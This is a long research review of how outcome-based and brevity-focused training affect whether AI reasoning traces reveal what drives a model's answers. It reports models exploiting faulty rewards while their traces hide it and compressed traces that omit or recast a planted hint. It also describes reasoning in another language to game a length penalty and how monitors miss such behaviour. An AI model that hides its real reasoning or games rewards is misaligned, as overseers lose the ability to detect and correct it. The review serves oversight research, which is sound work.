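To look for an explanation inside the models, Xiong and colleagues first measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about each next token. Checkpoints with lower entropy were usually more monitorable, with a correlation of −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. The researchers suggest that training narrows the model's responses to fewer reasoning patterns, which a monitor can follow more easily. But entropy usually falls during this kind of training, and monitorability rose in the early steps, so the two could be correlated without one causing the other.

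They then measured attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier tokens when producing a new one. In more monitorable checkpoints, both the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, while the answer tended to attend less to the trace. Xiong and colleagues therefore attribute the gains mainly to narrower responses and stronger attention to the prompt, not to greater reliance on the written reasoning.

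The hint in a hint test is part of the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention the hint more often, and score better, without depending any more on its reasoning trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". Closer attention to the prompt could also explain why instruction-following data helped so much, since those tasks reward a model for noticing every requirement.

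Another of their tests had more favourable results. They gave each model a trace written by a stronger model, changed the conclusion at the end, and checked whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher g-mean² tended to follow the altered conclusion more closely. For the smaller model, this held in mathematics but varied on general questions. Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, so this test is stronger evidence that the trace influences the answer. It doesn't show that the earlier steps matter, because a model that only copied the last line would also pass.

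### Does the answer depend on the trace?

Yu and colleagues addressed that gap by testing the whole trace. They developed two measures and applied them to the models they had trained on 40 puzzle and arithmetic tasks.

**Causal importance of reasoning** (CIR) measures how much the trace changes the model's answer. The researchers cut the trace off after each token, force the model to answer, and record the probability of the answer it originally gave. They compare this with the probability after the full trace, using Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

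CIR = average over all cut-off points of JS(probability at the cut-off, probability after the full trace)

In the cinema question, suppose the model gives 185 a probability of 95% after the full trace. If the probability at some cut-off is only 10%, the divergence at that point is about 0.43, using natural logarithms. If it is already 90%, the divergence is about 0.005. A score near zero suggests the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the trace.

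**Sufficiency of reasoning** (SR) measures whether a reader can get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer, then ask another language model to work it out from the trace, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A trace can skip steps and still pass, but a low score is good evidence that the trace is vague.

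In a 3-billion-parameter model, CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Training didn't damage the traces on most tasks, but it didn't reliably improve them either. Traces that were informative at the start tended to stay informative, especially as measured by SR.

Some of the surviving traces were almost empty. On one type of number puzzle, a Llama model ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the same behaviour in a model that reads several proposed solutions and gives a final answer. Because the proposed solutions already contained most of the work, training the model without a trace made it only slightly less accurate.

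Yu and colleagues also trained a version of their model to answer directly. On the tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the version that wrote a trace finished about 5 percentage points behind the direct one, but on the other tasks it finished 18 points ahead. So the traces that mattered least were mostly on tasks the model could learn without them.

On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where a trace is more useful, outcome-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Across the 40 puzzle tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only when accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Both rose on the MATH problems with a gain of 45 points, which suggests that 50 isn't a fixed threshold.

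### Making the trace matter again

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. They chose eight tasks on which both measures had fallen close to zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions by o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had asked o3-mini to explain each step as if teaching a student. The training text included the reasoning but not the tagged final answer.

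CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1 with no worked solutions, compared with about 0.4 and 0.65 with 64. Even two or eight worked solutions helped. Accuracy also improved with more of them, from about 30% with none to 50–63% with the larger sets. The models could evidently learn to use their traces on these tasks, but outcome-only training had not led them to do so.

Their other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

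reward = outcome score + weight × SR (or CIR)

With a weight of 1, this improved the traces while keeping accuracy about the same as under the outcome-only reward. Rewarding either measure generally improved the other. A model could raise its SR score by copying the question into the trace, so Yu and colleagues removed any paraphrase of the question and measured again. The stricter score also rose, so copying alone can't explain most of the improvement.

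This remedy grades the trace, which conflicts with the private-space argument. SR rewards a model for giving a clear route to its answer, but the model could give one and still leave out a hint or a bad intention. Yu and colleagues did not test whether the reward made such omissions more common.

Other attempts to reward better reasoning have had mixed results. *FaithRL* (2026) reports that when a model received feedback on each step of its reasoning, the share of steps supported by the evidence rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary outcome-based training brought no meaningful improvement. This is a narrower meaning of "faithful" than the usual one, because the evidence can support a step that didn't influence the answer.

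*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally declined during outcome-based training of models that handle both images and text. When the researchers gave credit only for correct answers with consistent reasoning, the models learned shortcuts that satisfied the check instead of learning to tell valid from invalid reasoning. Whether rewarding the reasoning helps therefore depends on how easily a model can earn the reward without reasoning better.

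### When the reward conflicts with the instructions

So far, the graders have mostly rewarded what the prompt asked for. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models with graders that rewarded something else. They used three open reasoning models with between 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, and three tasks:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the grader rewarded responses that exceeded it.
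- The prompt asked for a comparison of two responses that people had liked equally, and the grader rewarded a preference for the one written by Google's Gemini.
- The prompt asked for a working program, and the grader rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

In each case, a control model was trained on the same prompts with the intended reward. By the end of training, the models trained with the faulty reward followed it in 87% of their responses on average, compared with 5% for the controls.

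A monitor that saw the prompt and the trace, but not the final output, caught only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward, and the average g-mean² was 0.13. On the word-limit task, a model might write in its trace mainly about staying within the limit and then produce three times as many words as allowed. On the coding task, some traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A more capable monitor helped when the trace contained a draft of the program, but it couldn't recover information missing from the trace.

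This is strong evidence that an ungraded trace can fail to reveal what a model has learned to do. The title's claim that monitorability degrades is less certain, because the main result is that monitorability stayed low as exploitation became more common, not that it fell from a high starting point. The tests also withheld the output, and a word count could have revealed the first kind of exploit.

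The result didn't depend on the conflict between prompt and reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt but still rewarded long responses, average g-mean² was about the same, at 0.19 compared with 0.21 with the limit. One model was easier to monitor in this version because its traces listed many topics to cover, which suggested that a long response would follow.

Yan and Hewitt also made the traces more revealing. They had a language model study responses and rewards from the first training run and describe what the grader seemed to favour. In a second run, they included this description in half of the prompts when sampling responses, but trained the model on those responses as if the description had not been there. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and traces began to include statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". But on the comparison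 task, the monitor raised more false alarms about control models that behaved as intended.

### Vestigial reasoning

Vestigial reasoning is text that stays in a model's reasoning trace after it has stopped helping the model reach its answer. It arises because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful responses, whether or not it caused the success.

Suppose a model often answers questions like the cinema one. Early in training, responses that include the step "two breaks, not three" are right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for those without it, so training makes the written step more common. Meanwhile, the network gets better at counting the breaks silently, until both kinds of response are right 95% of the time. Both then earn the same reward on average, so the written step can stay at whatever frequency it has reached.

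This is one possible explanation for the plateau in hint disclosure. At first, writing out relevant considerations may help a model get answers right, so training favours explicit reasoning in general. Once the model can do as well without writing them out, that pressure disappears, and disclosure stops improving well short of 100%. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this account but don't establish it. A length penalty would add pressure against writing text the model doesn't use.

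Researchers have several ways to tell vestigial text from useful reasoning, and each can mislead. The simplest is to delete the text and see whether the answer changes, as CIR does. But deleting a double-check that found no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, even though checking may prevent errors on other questions. A better test would compare accuracy over many questions with and without this kind of text.

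Yu and colleagues trained a second model without a trace, which shows whether a model needs the trace to learn the task but not whether the first model ignores the trace it writes. Researchers can get better evidence of whether a model uses its trace by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes to match, as long as they alter the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion.

Yan and Hewitt also gave traces from a trained model to the original model and let it write the answer. On the word-limit task, traces that never openly mentioned exceeding the limit made the original model exceed it about as often as traces that did, because their long lists of topics were enough. So although the discussion of the word limit may have been vestigial, other parts of the same traces could still lead to an overlong response. The test was less informative on the comparison task because many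 traces ended with the scores, which the original model copied.

*Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes whether the stated reasoning supports the answer from whether the model kept writing after it had committed to that answer. A step can be correct but come too late to affect the answer. The researchers trained a probe to detect this commitment from the model's activations, and used it to filter the reward. Writing after commitment, which they call "theater", fell by 11% to 100% across four subject areas and two model designs.

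Text written after a model has committed to an answer may still be useful to people. A student can check a correct derivation whether or not the model needed it. Someone monitoring the model has more reason to worry, because the text may describe a method the model no longer uses.

### Why the studies disagree

The main results concern models of very different sizes and several different properties of the trace:

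| Study | Models | What it measured | Result of outcome-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A Claude model | Disclosure of hints | Rose, then levelled off at 20% to 28% |
| OpenAI | Two large OpenAI runs | Monitorability on a broad set of tests | Rose early, then changed little |
| Xiong and colleagues | 1.5 and 4 billion parameters | Monitorability, mostly in hint tests | Early gains that depended on the data |
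| Yu and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Influence and sufficiency of the trace | Mixed, with traces on many tasks losing influence |
| Yan and Hewitt | 20 to 120 billion parameters | Detection of behaviour learned from a faulty reward | Low throughout |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies use different measures, and a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the others. Xiong and colleagues' attention results suggest that a model can get better at mentioning hints without its answers depending more on its trace. Conversely, Bürger and colleagues' medical models needed their traces to reach a diagnosis, but the traces almost never mentioned that the patient's sex had influenced it.

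The results also depend on whether a model has already learned to write reasoning traces. Yu and colleagues' models could follow instructions but had not learned to write traces, and many of their traces became empty or irrelevant. Xiong and colleagues started with models that already wrote long traces, and mostly saw early gains. Practicing first on just 64 worked solutions was enough to make Yu and colleagues' models keep and use their traces, which fits Xiong and colleagues' result.

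The starting model also mattered when Sullivan and Koller tested whether models from separate runs of the same training could follow one another's traces. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were worse at this than models of similar accuracy trained to imitate worked solutions, which suggests that reward training changed the traces differently in each run. The reverse was true for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. A developer therefore can't assume that a model from a second run of the same training will be a good monitor for the first.

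Harder problems can raise or lower monitorability. A hard problem can force a model to rely on its trace, as the MATH results suggest. But Xiong and colleagues found that hint tests gave lower monitorability scores on harder questions. A hint lets the model skip work it would otherwise have to show in the trace, and a model gains more from the hint when it can't solve the problem itself. Training on very hard problems also produced little monitorability. The smaller model averaged 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easy problems, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn consistent habits.

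The effect of reasoning length also depends on when researchers change it. OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer while answering. But when Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly more capable. They suggest that the extra room encouraged repetitive or unfocused reasoning.

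Model size alone explains less. Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model ended with clearer traces on more tasks than their 1.5-billion-parameter one, but its traces still had almost no influence on some answers. Yan and Hewitt's much larger models did badly when the reward was faulty. OpenAI's two runs from 2025 are still the best evidence that ordinary outcome-based training leaves monitorability intact at large scale. They predate GPT-6 Astra, whose lower monitorability may have causes other than its grader.

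## Does pressure to be brief remove the reasoning that matters?

Long reasoning traces are slow and expensive to produce, so developers often train models to write less. This could make models harder to oversee, since OpenAI found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. In direct tests, moderate pressure mostly removes repetition and second-guessing, and a monitor can usually still see what influenced an answer. Under the heaviest pressure, some traces no longer include the real reason for the answer, and the final answer often contains only the result.

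### Answers that arrive too late

Training can shorten responses even when the reward has no explicit length term. Developers cap the number of tokens in each response, and the software cuts off the rest. A response that reaches the cap before giving its answer gets no reward, just as a response without the required box gets none from a strict grader.

In an invented example, a model sometimes reasons carefully and sometimes briefly. Careful responses are right 90% of the time if they finish, but 30% hit the length limit first. Brief responses are right 75% of the time and always finish.

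careful: 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

brief: 1.00 × 0.75 = 0.75

Training therefore makes brief responses more common. If the developer raised the limit so that 95% of careful responses finished, careful responses would average 0.855 and training would make them more common instead.

When the token limit covers both the reasoning trace and the final response, an explanation before the boxed answer uses tokens that the model may need to reach that answer. An explanation after the box is less risky, because the grader may still find the answer even if the software cuts off the end.

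### How GRPO's averaging affects length

The standard version of GRPO averages each response's advantage over the response's tokens, so each token gets only a share:

weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the response

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this reinforces right responses more per token when they are short, and penalizes wrong responses less per token when they are long. A model that is going to be wrong therefore does better by giving a longer response.

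Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum length, and stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. The table compares the two methods on an invented group of two right and two wrong responses, with 1,000 as the constant.

| Response | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
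|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.005 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.0005 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong response gets a fifth of the penalty that each token of the short one gets. Under Dr. GRPO the penalties are equal. (The overall difference in scale doesn't matter, because developers can adjust the size of the updates separately.)

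Dropping the division by the standard deviation also reduces the weight of rare successes. In the earlier examples, a single success among 16 responses had an advantage of +3.87, five times that of a success in the group of eight. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.375, a ratio of 2.5, so a rare bare answer that happened to succeed would spread more slowly.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong responses much shorter, without lowering accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found GRPO's division by response length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm whose formula doesn't include it. The resulting bias has therefore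 probably affected many runs that never used GRPO.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging tended to write longer responses when it was wrong. Some of that gap would exist anyway, because models write more on problems they find hard. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that longer traces from Qwen3-4B tended to be less accurate in ordinary samples, with a correlation of −0.25. The correlation was about zero among traces that followed the same plan and differed only in length.

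A longer trace is therefore poor evidence that a model is explaining itself more fully, since much of the growth may be in its wrong responses. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this bias to the choice of averaging rule, not to the grader's rewards for verifiable answers. It also notes that Dr. GRPO has the drawback of noisier updates.

### Three explicit rewards for brevity

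Developers who want shorter responses usually change the reward or the token limit deliberately. Three common methods apply the pressure in different ways.

**A hard budget** turns the ordinary token limit into a tool. In *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the grader sees only the first *L* tokens of each response:

reward = 1 if those tokens contain a correct answer, and 0 otherwise

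A response already within the token limit gains nothing by being shorter. Hou and colleagues lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000, and stated it in the prompt.

**A target length** makes the model aim for a particular number. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question, with targets chosen at random between 100 and 4,000:

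reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |target − length|

A response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus a penalty for each token above or below a target length. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 1,400 tokens scores 0.88. With a target of 500, a correct response of 4,000 tokens scores −0.05, slightly worse than a wrong response of exactly 500. Because the penalty also applies to short responses, a model that finishes early scores better if it keeps writing until it reaches the target.

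Aggarwal and Welleck then trained a variant that treats the length target as a maximum. A correct response exactly at the maximum earns 0.5, shorter correct ones earn more, and wrong ones earn nothing. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both versions to train a model from the Korean company Naver, first with exact targets for about 300 training steps and then with maximums for about 100.

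**A group length reward** compares each response with others to the same question. The method comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025):

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

reward = correctness + β × length score

A wrong response's length score is capped at zero, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The length score is multiplied by β, which sets how much length matters. If a group's responses range from 200 to 1,000 tokens, a correct response of 400 tokens has a length score of 0.5 − 200/800 = 0.25.

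| Length | Length score if correct | Length score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | +0.50 | 0 |
| 400 tokens | +0.25 | 0 |
| 600 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.50 |

This pressure has no natural stopping point. If training later lowers the range to 100–500 tokens, the same correct 400-token response scores −0.25.

A length score also removes a protection that explanations had on easy questions. When every response in a group is correct, an outcome-only reward gives the model no training signal. Adding a length score makes the rewards differ, but only by length. If all four responses in the table were correct, their advantages under standard GRPO would be +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. These values would be the same for any positive β, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so a small β would produce small advantages.

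### What disappears first

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that many traces contain a lot of text the model doesn't need. The table shows averages over four sets of mathematics problems, before training and after its final stage.

| Model | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
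| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

The loss was smallest in the model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary improvement from training may have hidden some of the harm from brevity. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME problems fell sharply once its traces became shorter than a certain length.

To see what the shorter responses left out, Hou and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared per 1,000 tokens in one model's responses. Words that signal hesitation or self-correction became much rarer, words that signal checking became slightly rarer, and words associated with calculation became slightly more common. They also used a language model to label each step, and the share of steps spent reassessing the solution, exploring alternatives and presenting the answer fell. Hou and colleagues describe such steps as relatively redundant, but users may find a clearly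 presented answer worth the extra tokens.

They also tested readability with perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts the text. It barely changed for any of the three models, so the shorter traces were not written in an unusual shorthand. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a trace leaves out the reason for an answer, because a smooth argument is easy to predict even when it is missing a premise.

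Shortening a model's reasoning does more harm when it removes checks than when it removes padding. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, longer versions of the same plan gave most models little or no benefit. Where they did help, the extra text tended to contain steps that checked a result. L1 also includes fewer of those steps when its responses are shorter. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words for self-correction and verification were about half as common in its 512-token responses as in its 4,096-token ones.

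Their model also wrote less in the final answer. The relative lengths of the trace and the answer stayed fairly constant, so at short lengths the answer was often only the result. This is the most direct evidence that pressure on length removes explanation. Every token of explanation counted towards the total, though no format rule forbade explaining. A developer who wanted to shorten only the trace could leave the final answer out of the count.

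Shorter text can also help readers. Roytburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which verbose traces made weaker models worse at overseeing stronger ones and gave human readers more to keep in mind. But *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (2026), which proposes a compression method, acknowledges that shorter reasoning can be harder to audit if compression removes context or intermediate steps.

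*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to compress their reasoning in one area, such as mathematics, became less wordy on every kind of task. The method shortened only responses to questions the model had already mastered, and it cut average length by 20% to 40% without losing accuracy. Because the compression spreads to other subjects, a developer who checks only mathematics scores could miss a change in how the model reasons about a patient or a loan application.

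### Can an observer still predict the model's decisions?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with each of the three methods on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the nine resulting models on other subjects, running those trained with L1 at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of 15 settings.

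They measured faithfulness by **simulatability**, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its explanations. In six of the seven tasks, the model read a short description of a person and predicted something about them, such as whether they had diabetes, would leave their job or earned more than $50,000. In the seventh, it chose which group a self-driving car should spare.

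The observer, another language model, saw the model's answer about one case and had to guess its answer about a similar one. It guessed once without the trace from the original case and once with it. **Normalized simulatability gain** (NSG), introduced in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides:

NSG = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

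A score of 1 means the trace makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it lowers accuracy. For Qwen3-8B before training, the trace raised the observers' accuracy from 68.30% to 77.76%. That is 9.46 of a possible 31.70 points, or an NSG of 29.8%.

| NSG (%) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for brevity | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
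| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Group length reward | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. But the group length reward made Qwen3-8B's traces 65% shorter while its NSG rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the rise may be partly chance, but there is no sign of a loss. ThinkPrune also shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by 29% and Qwen3-8B's by 42% without reducing NSG.

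L1 accounts for eight of the 11 falls. It also barely taught Olmo3-7B to follow length targets. Given targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the model wrote an average of 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens on mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 92% to about 70%. ThinkPrune and the group length reward kept all three models at 90% or above. The 11 falls are therefore stronger evidence about L1, as trained here, than about brevity in general.

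### Predictable traces and unpredictable models

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the lost NSG to inconsistent answers rather than to the text of the traces. If a model answers yes to the same question only 60% of the time, an observer who always guesses yes can be right at most 60% of the time, however good the trace is. They measured this limit by asking each question ten times and counting how often the model gave its most common answer.

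Across the 15 settings, changes in NSG correlated more strongly with changes in this consistency (0.87) than with changes in trace length (0.46). In eight of the 11 settings where NSG fell, inconsistent answers accounted for more than half of the loss.

Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes on the diabetes task for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1, at the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and about a quarter for those with normal glucose. The traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but the answers no longer followed it reliably, so NSG fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. On other tasks the models became more consistent, and NSG rose.

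Training for brevity also made the traces less informative when a small change to the case changed the model's answer. Even before training, traces slightly misled observers in these cases. In one, Olmo3-7B dismissed a patient's low genetic risk and concluded that glucose was the main factor, but it changed its answer for an otherwise identical patient with medium genetic risk. All three observers who had read the trace guessed the second answer wrong. Training lowered observers' accuracy on such cases by a further 3 to 8 points in ten of the 15 settings, and consistency can't explain that part of the loss.

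Simulatability is also an imperfect measure, because an explanation can help an observer predict a model's answer without describing the model's internal process. Language models acting as observers also "can bypass explanations", in the words of the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), because they may know enough to guess the answer anyway. NSG partly corrects for this by subtracting what the observer could predict without the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also avoided using the strongest models as observers, since those left less room for a trace to help.

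### Can a monitor still see what swayed the answer?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability with versions of the hint test, which they scored using g-mean². One test for sycophancy asked the model for its view on a question, such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy, in a prompt that also contained evidence of the user's opinions. Sometimes the prompt summarized those opinions plainly, and sometimes the model had to infer them from emails or browsing history.

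Brevity did little harm. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces usually summarised the user's views first and then related the answer to them. A model can mention a user's politics in one sentence, and doing so is natural when the task is to advise that user.

The other test used 150 medical exam questions, with an added sentence claiming either that most of the model's colleagues believed a wrong answer or that doctors most often diagnosed it. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. With L1's 512-token target, however, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

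The amount of compression (correlation 0.68) predicted the loss better than the absolute length of the traces did, although a short trace has less room to mention the added sentence. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but its traces had been compressed more, and it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. On a set of general-knowledge questions, for example, Olmo3-7B's traces had fallen from 3,162 tokens to 783 (75%), while Qwen3-8B's had fallen from 1,595 to 588 (63%).

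One possible reason is that models differ in how much padding they start with. A concise model may mention everything relevant in 600 tokens, while a wordy one that has to cut three quarters of its text may also drop relevant details. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test this directly. The training method may also matter. On the general-knowledge questions, the group length reward shortened Qwen3-4B's traces by 78% and L1's tightest target shortened them by 82%, but only L1 caused the large loss of monitorability.

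Some of the heavily compressed traces hid the added sentence's influence by leaving the sentence out. For Qwen3-8B with the 512-token target, the monitor judged that the trace had ignored the sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% before training. In one question, a patient developed a high temperature and rigid muscles after surgery, and the correct treatment was dantrolene. The added sentence favoured cyproheptadine. The model chose cyproheptadine both before and after training, but the original trace gave the sentence as the reason, while the compressed trace gave clinical reasons for the drug.

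Other traces kept the sentence but presented it as confirmation. One read, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect", as though the model had reached that conclusion independently. For Qwen3-4B, the share of such traces rose from 11% to 37%. Under the monitor's instructions, a suggestion that only confirms an answer does not count as influencing it, so part of the fall in g-mean² reflects this rule. A careful human reader would still see the colleagues' opinion and might be suspicious.

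A clinical argument and an honest mention of the colleagues' opinion can lead to the same answer, and a model under pressure to be brief may keep only one. The models trained on mathematics, not on these questions, so the pressure must have worked through their general writing habits.

G-mean² also measures how visible an influence is, not how strong it is. Training for brevity left the influence of users' opinions about the same or slightly weaker, but it made several models easier to sway with medical suggestions. After training with the group length reward, the claim about what doctors usually diagnose raised Olmo3-7B's rate of choosing the suggested answer by 39 percentage points, compared with 25 points before training. A monitor could score as well as before on such a model even though there would be more influenced answers to catch.

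### How far the results extend

Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and are where monitoring matters most. They considered a benchmark in which agents pursue hidden side tasks, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably. The models they used had at most 8 billion parameters. They also trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones frozen, which may change a model less than the full training large developers can afford.

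Two earlier experiments with length penalties disagree. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Pressure*, found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on simple artificial tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results make both outcomes plausible, since the loss of monitorability depended on the method, the task and the amount of compression.

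Brevity can also change what a model does, whether or not the change is visible in its trace. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals on harmful requests, unanswerable questions and questions in 29 languages. The compression method L1 reduced the share of harmful requests to which Qwen3-8B responded safely from 68.8% to 58.8%. The model also completed more harmful multi-step tasks, but it became slightly better at recognising unanswerable questions and working in other languages. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 left safety almost unchanged but cut recognition of unanswerable questions from 51.0% to 34.6%.

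Adding "Be concise" to Qwen3-8B's prompt, with no training, lowered its safety score on harmful requests from 68.8% to 63.0%. This suggests that some of the loss in safety comes from reasoning less, not from damage done by training. But the same prompt slightly reduced the number of harmful multi-step tasks the model completed, so shorter reasoning didn't make it less safe in every setting.

A combined score for efficiency and safety can hide such losses. Zeng, Chen and colleagues propose one that multiplies the square of the change in performance by the square root of the saving in length, with 1 as the break-even point. A compressed version of QwQ-32B scored 1.02 for safety, a slight net benefit, because its shorter traces offset a fall in its rate of safe responses from 64.2% to 54.2%.

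The same researchers also built a compression method that accounts for safety and trains on pairs of better and worse responses. It shortened reasoning by 19.3% and lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score by 3.8 points, compared with 10 for L1. The score rose on two other models. Most of the cuts Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested were much larger, so it remains unclear whether the method would protect safety under heavier compression.

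## Can models do the work without writing it down?

A grader or a length penalty can remove written reasoning with little loss of accuracy only if the model can reach the answer without it, and models can do more and more work silently. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

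### One pass through the network, or many

A model produces each token in a single run through its layers, called a forward pass. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but the number of layers limits how many steps that depend on each other it can do before it has to write something down.

In the cinema question, 3 × 55 and 2 × 10 don't depend on each other. A network can work out both at once and add them a few layers later, so the chain has only two links. A puzzle in which each of 30 moves depends on the position after the last one has a chain of 30, unless the network finds a shortcut. Suppose a network has 60 layers and needs ten of them for each dependent step. It can do six steps in one pass. If it writes down its position after the sixth move, the next pass can read that token at the first layer and do six more, so five passes are enough for the whole puzzle. (The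 layer counts are invented, and real networks don't divide their work so neatly.)

Hard problems have therefore needed written reasoning. Korbak, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, considers this lucky, because ten years earlier researchers had expected that nobody would be able to read an agent's goals and plans.

The limit depends on the problem and on how it is asked. A model may remember a result that a person would have to derive. It can also use the question's tokens to do more calculation in parallel. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, ryan_greenblatt notes that repeating a problem in the prompt substantially improves performance when the model writes no reasoning. The second copy contains no working, so the gain probably comes from the additional computation.

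### Measuring silent ability in minutes

Researchers usually express what a model can do without a trace as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The researchers first estimate how long each question takes a person. They have measured times for some benchmarks and ran small human trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, which saw examples of human times first. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate, which amounts to:

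P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and the horizon is 4 minutes, the model solves 80% of one-minute questions, 50% of four-minute questions and 20% of sixteen-minute ones.

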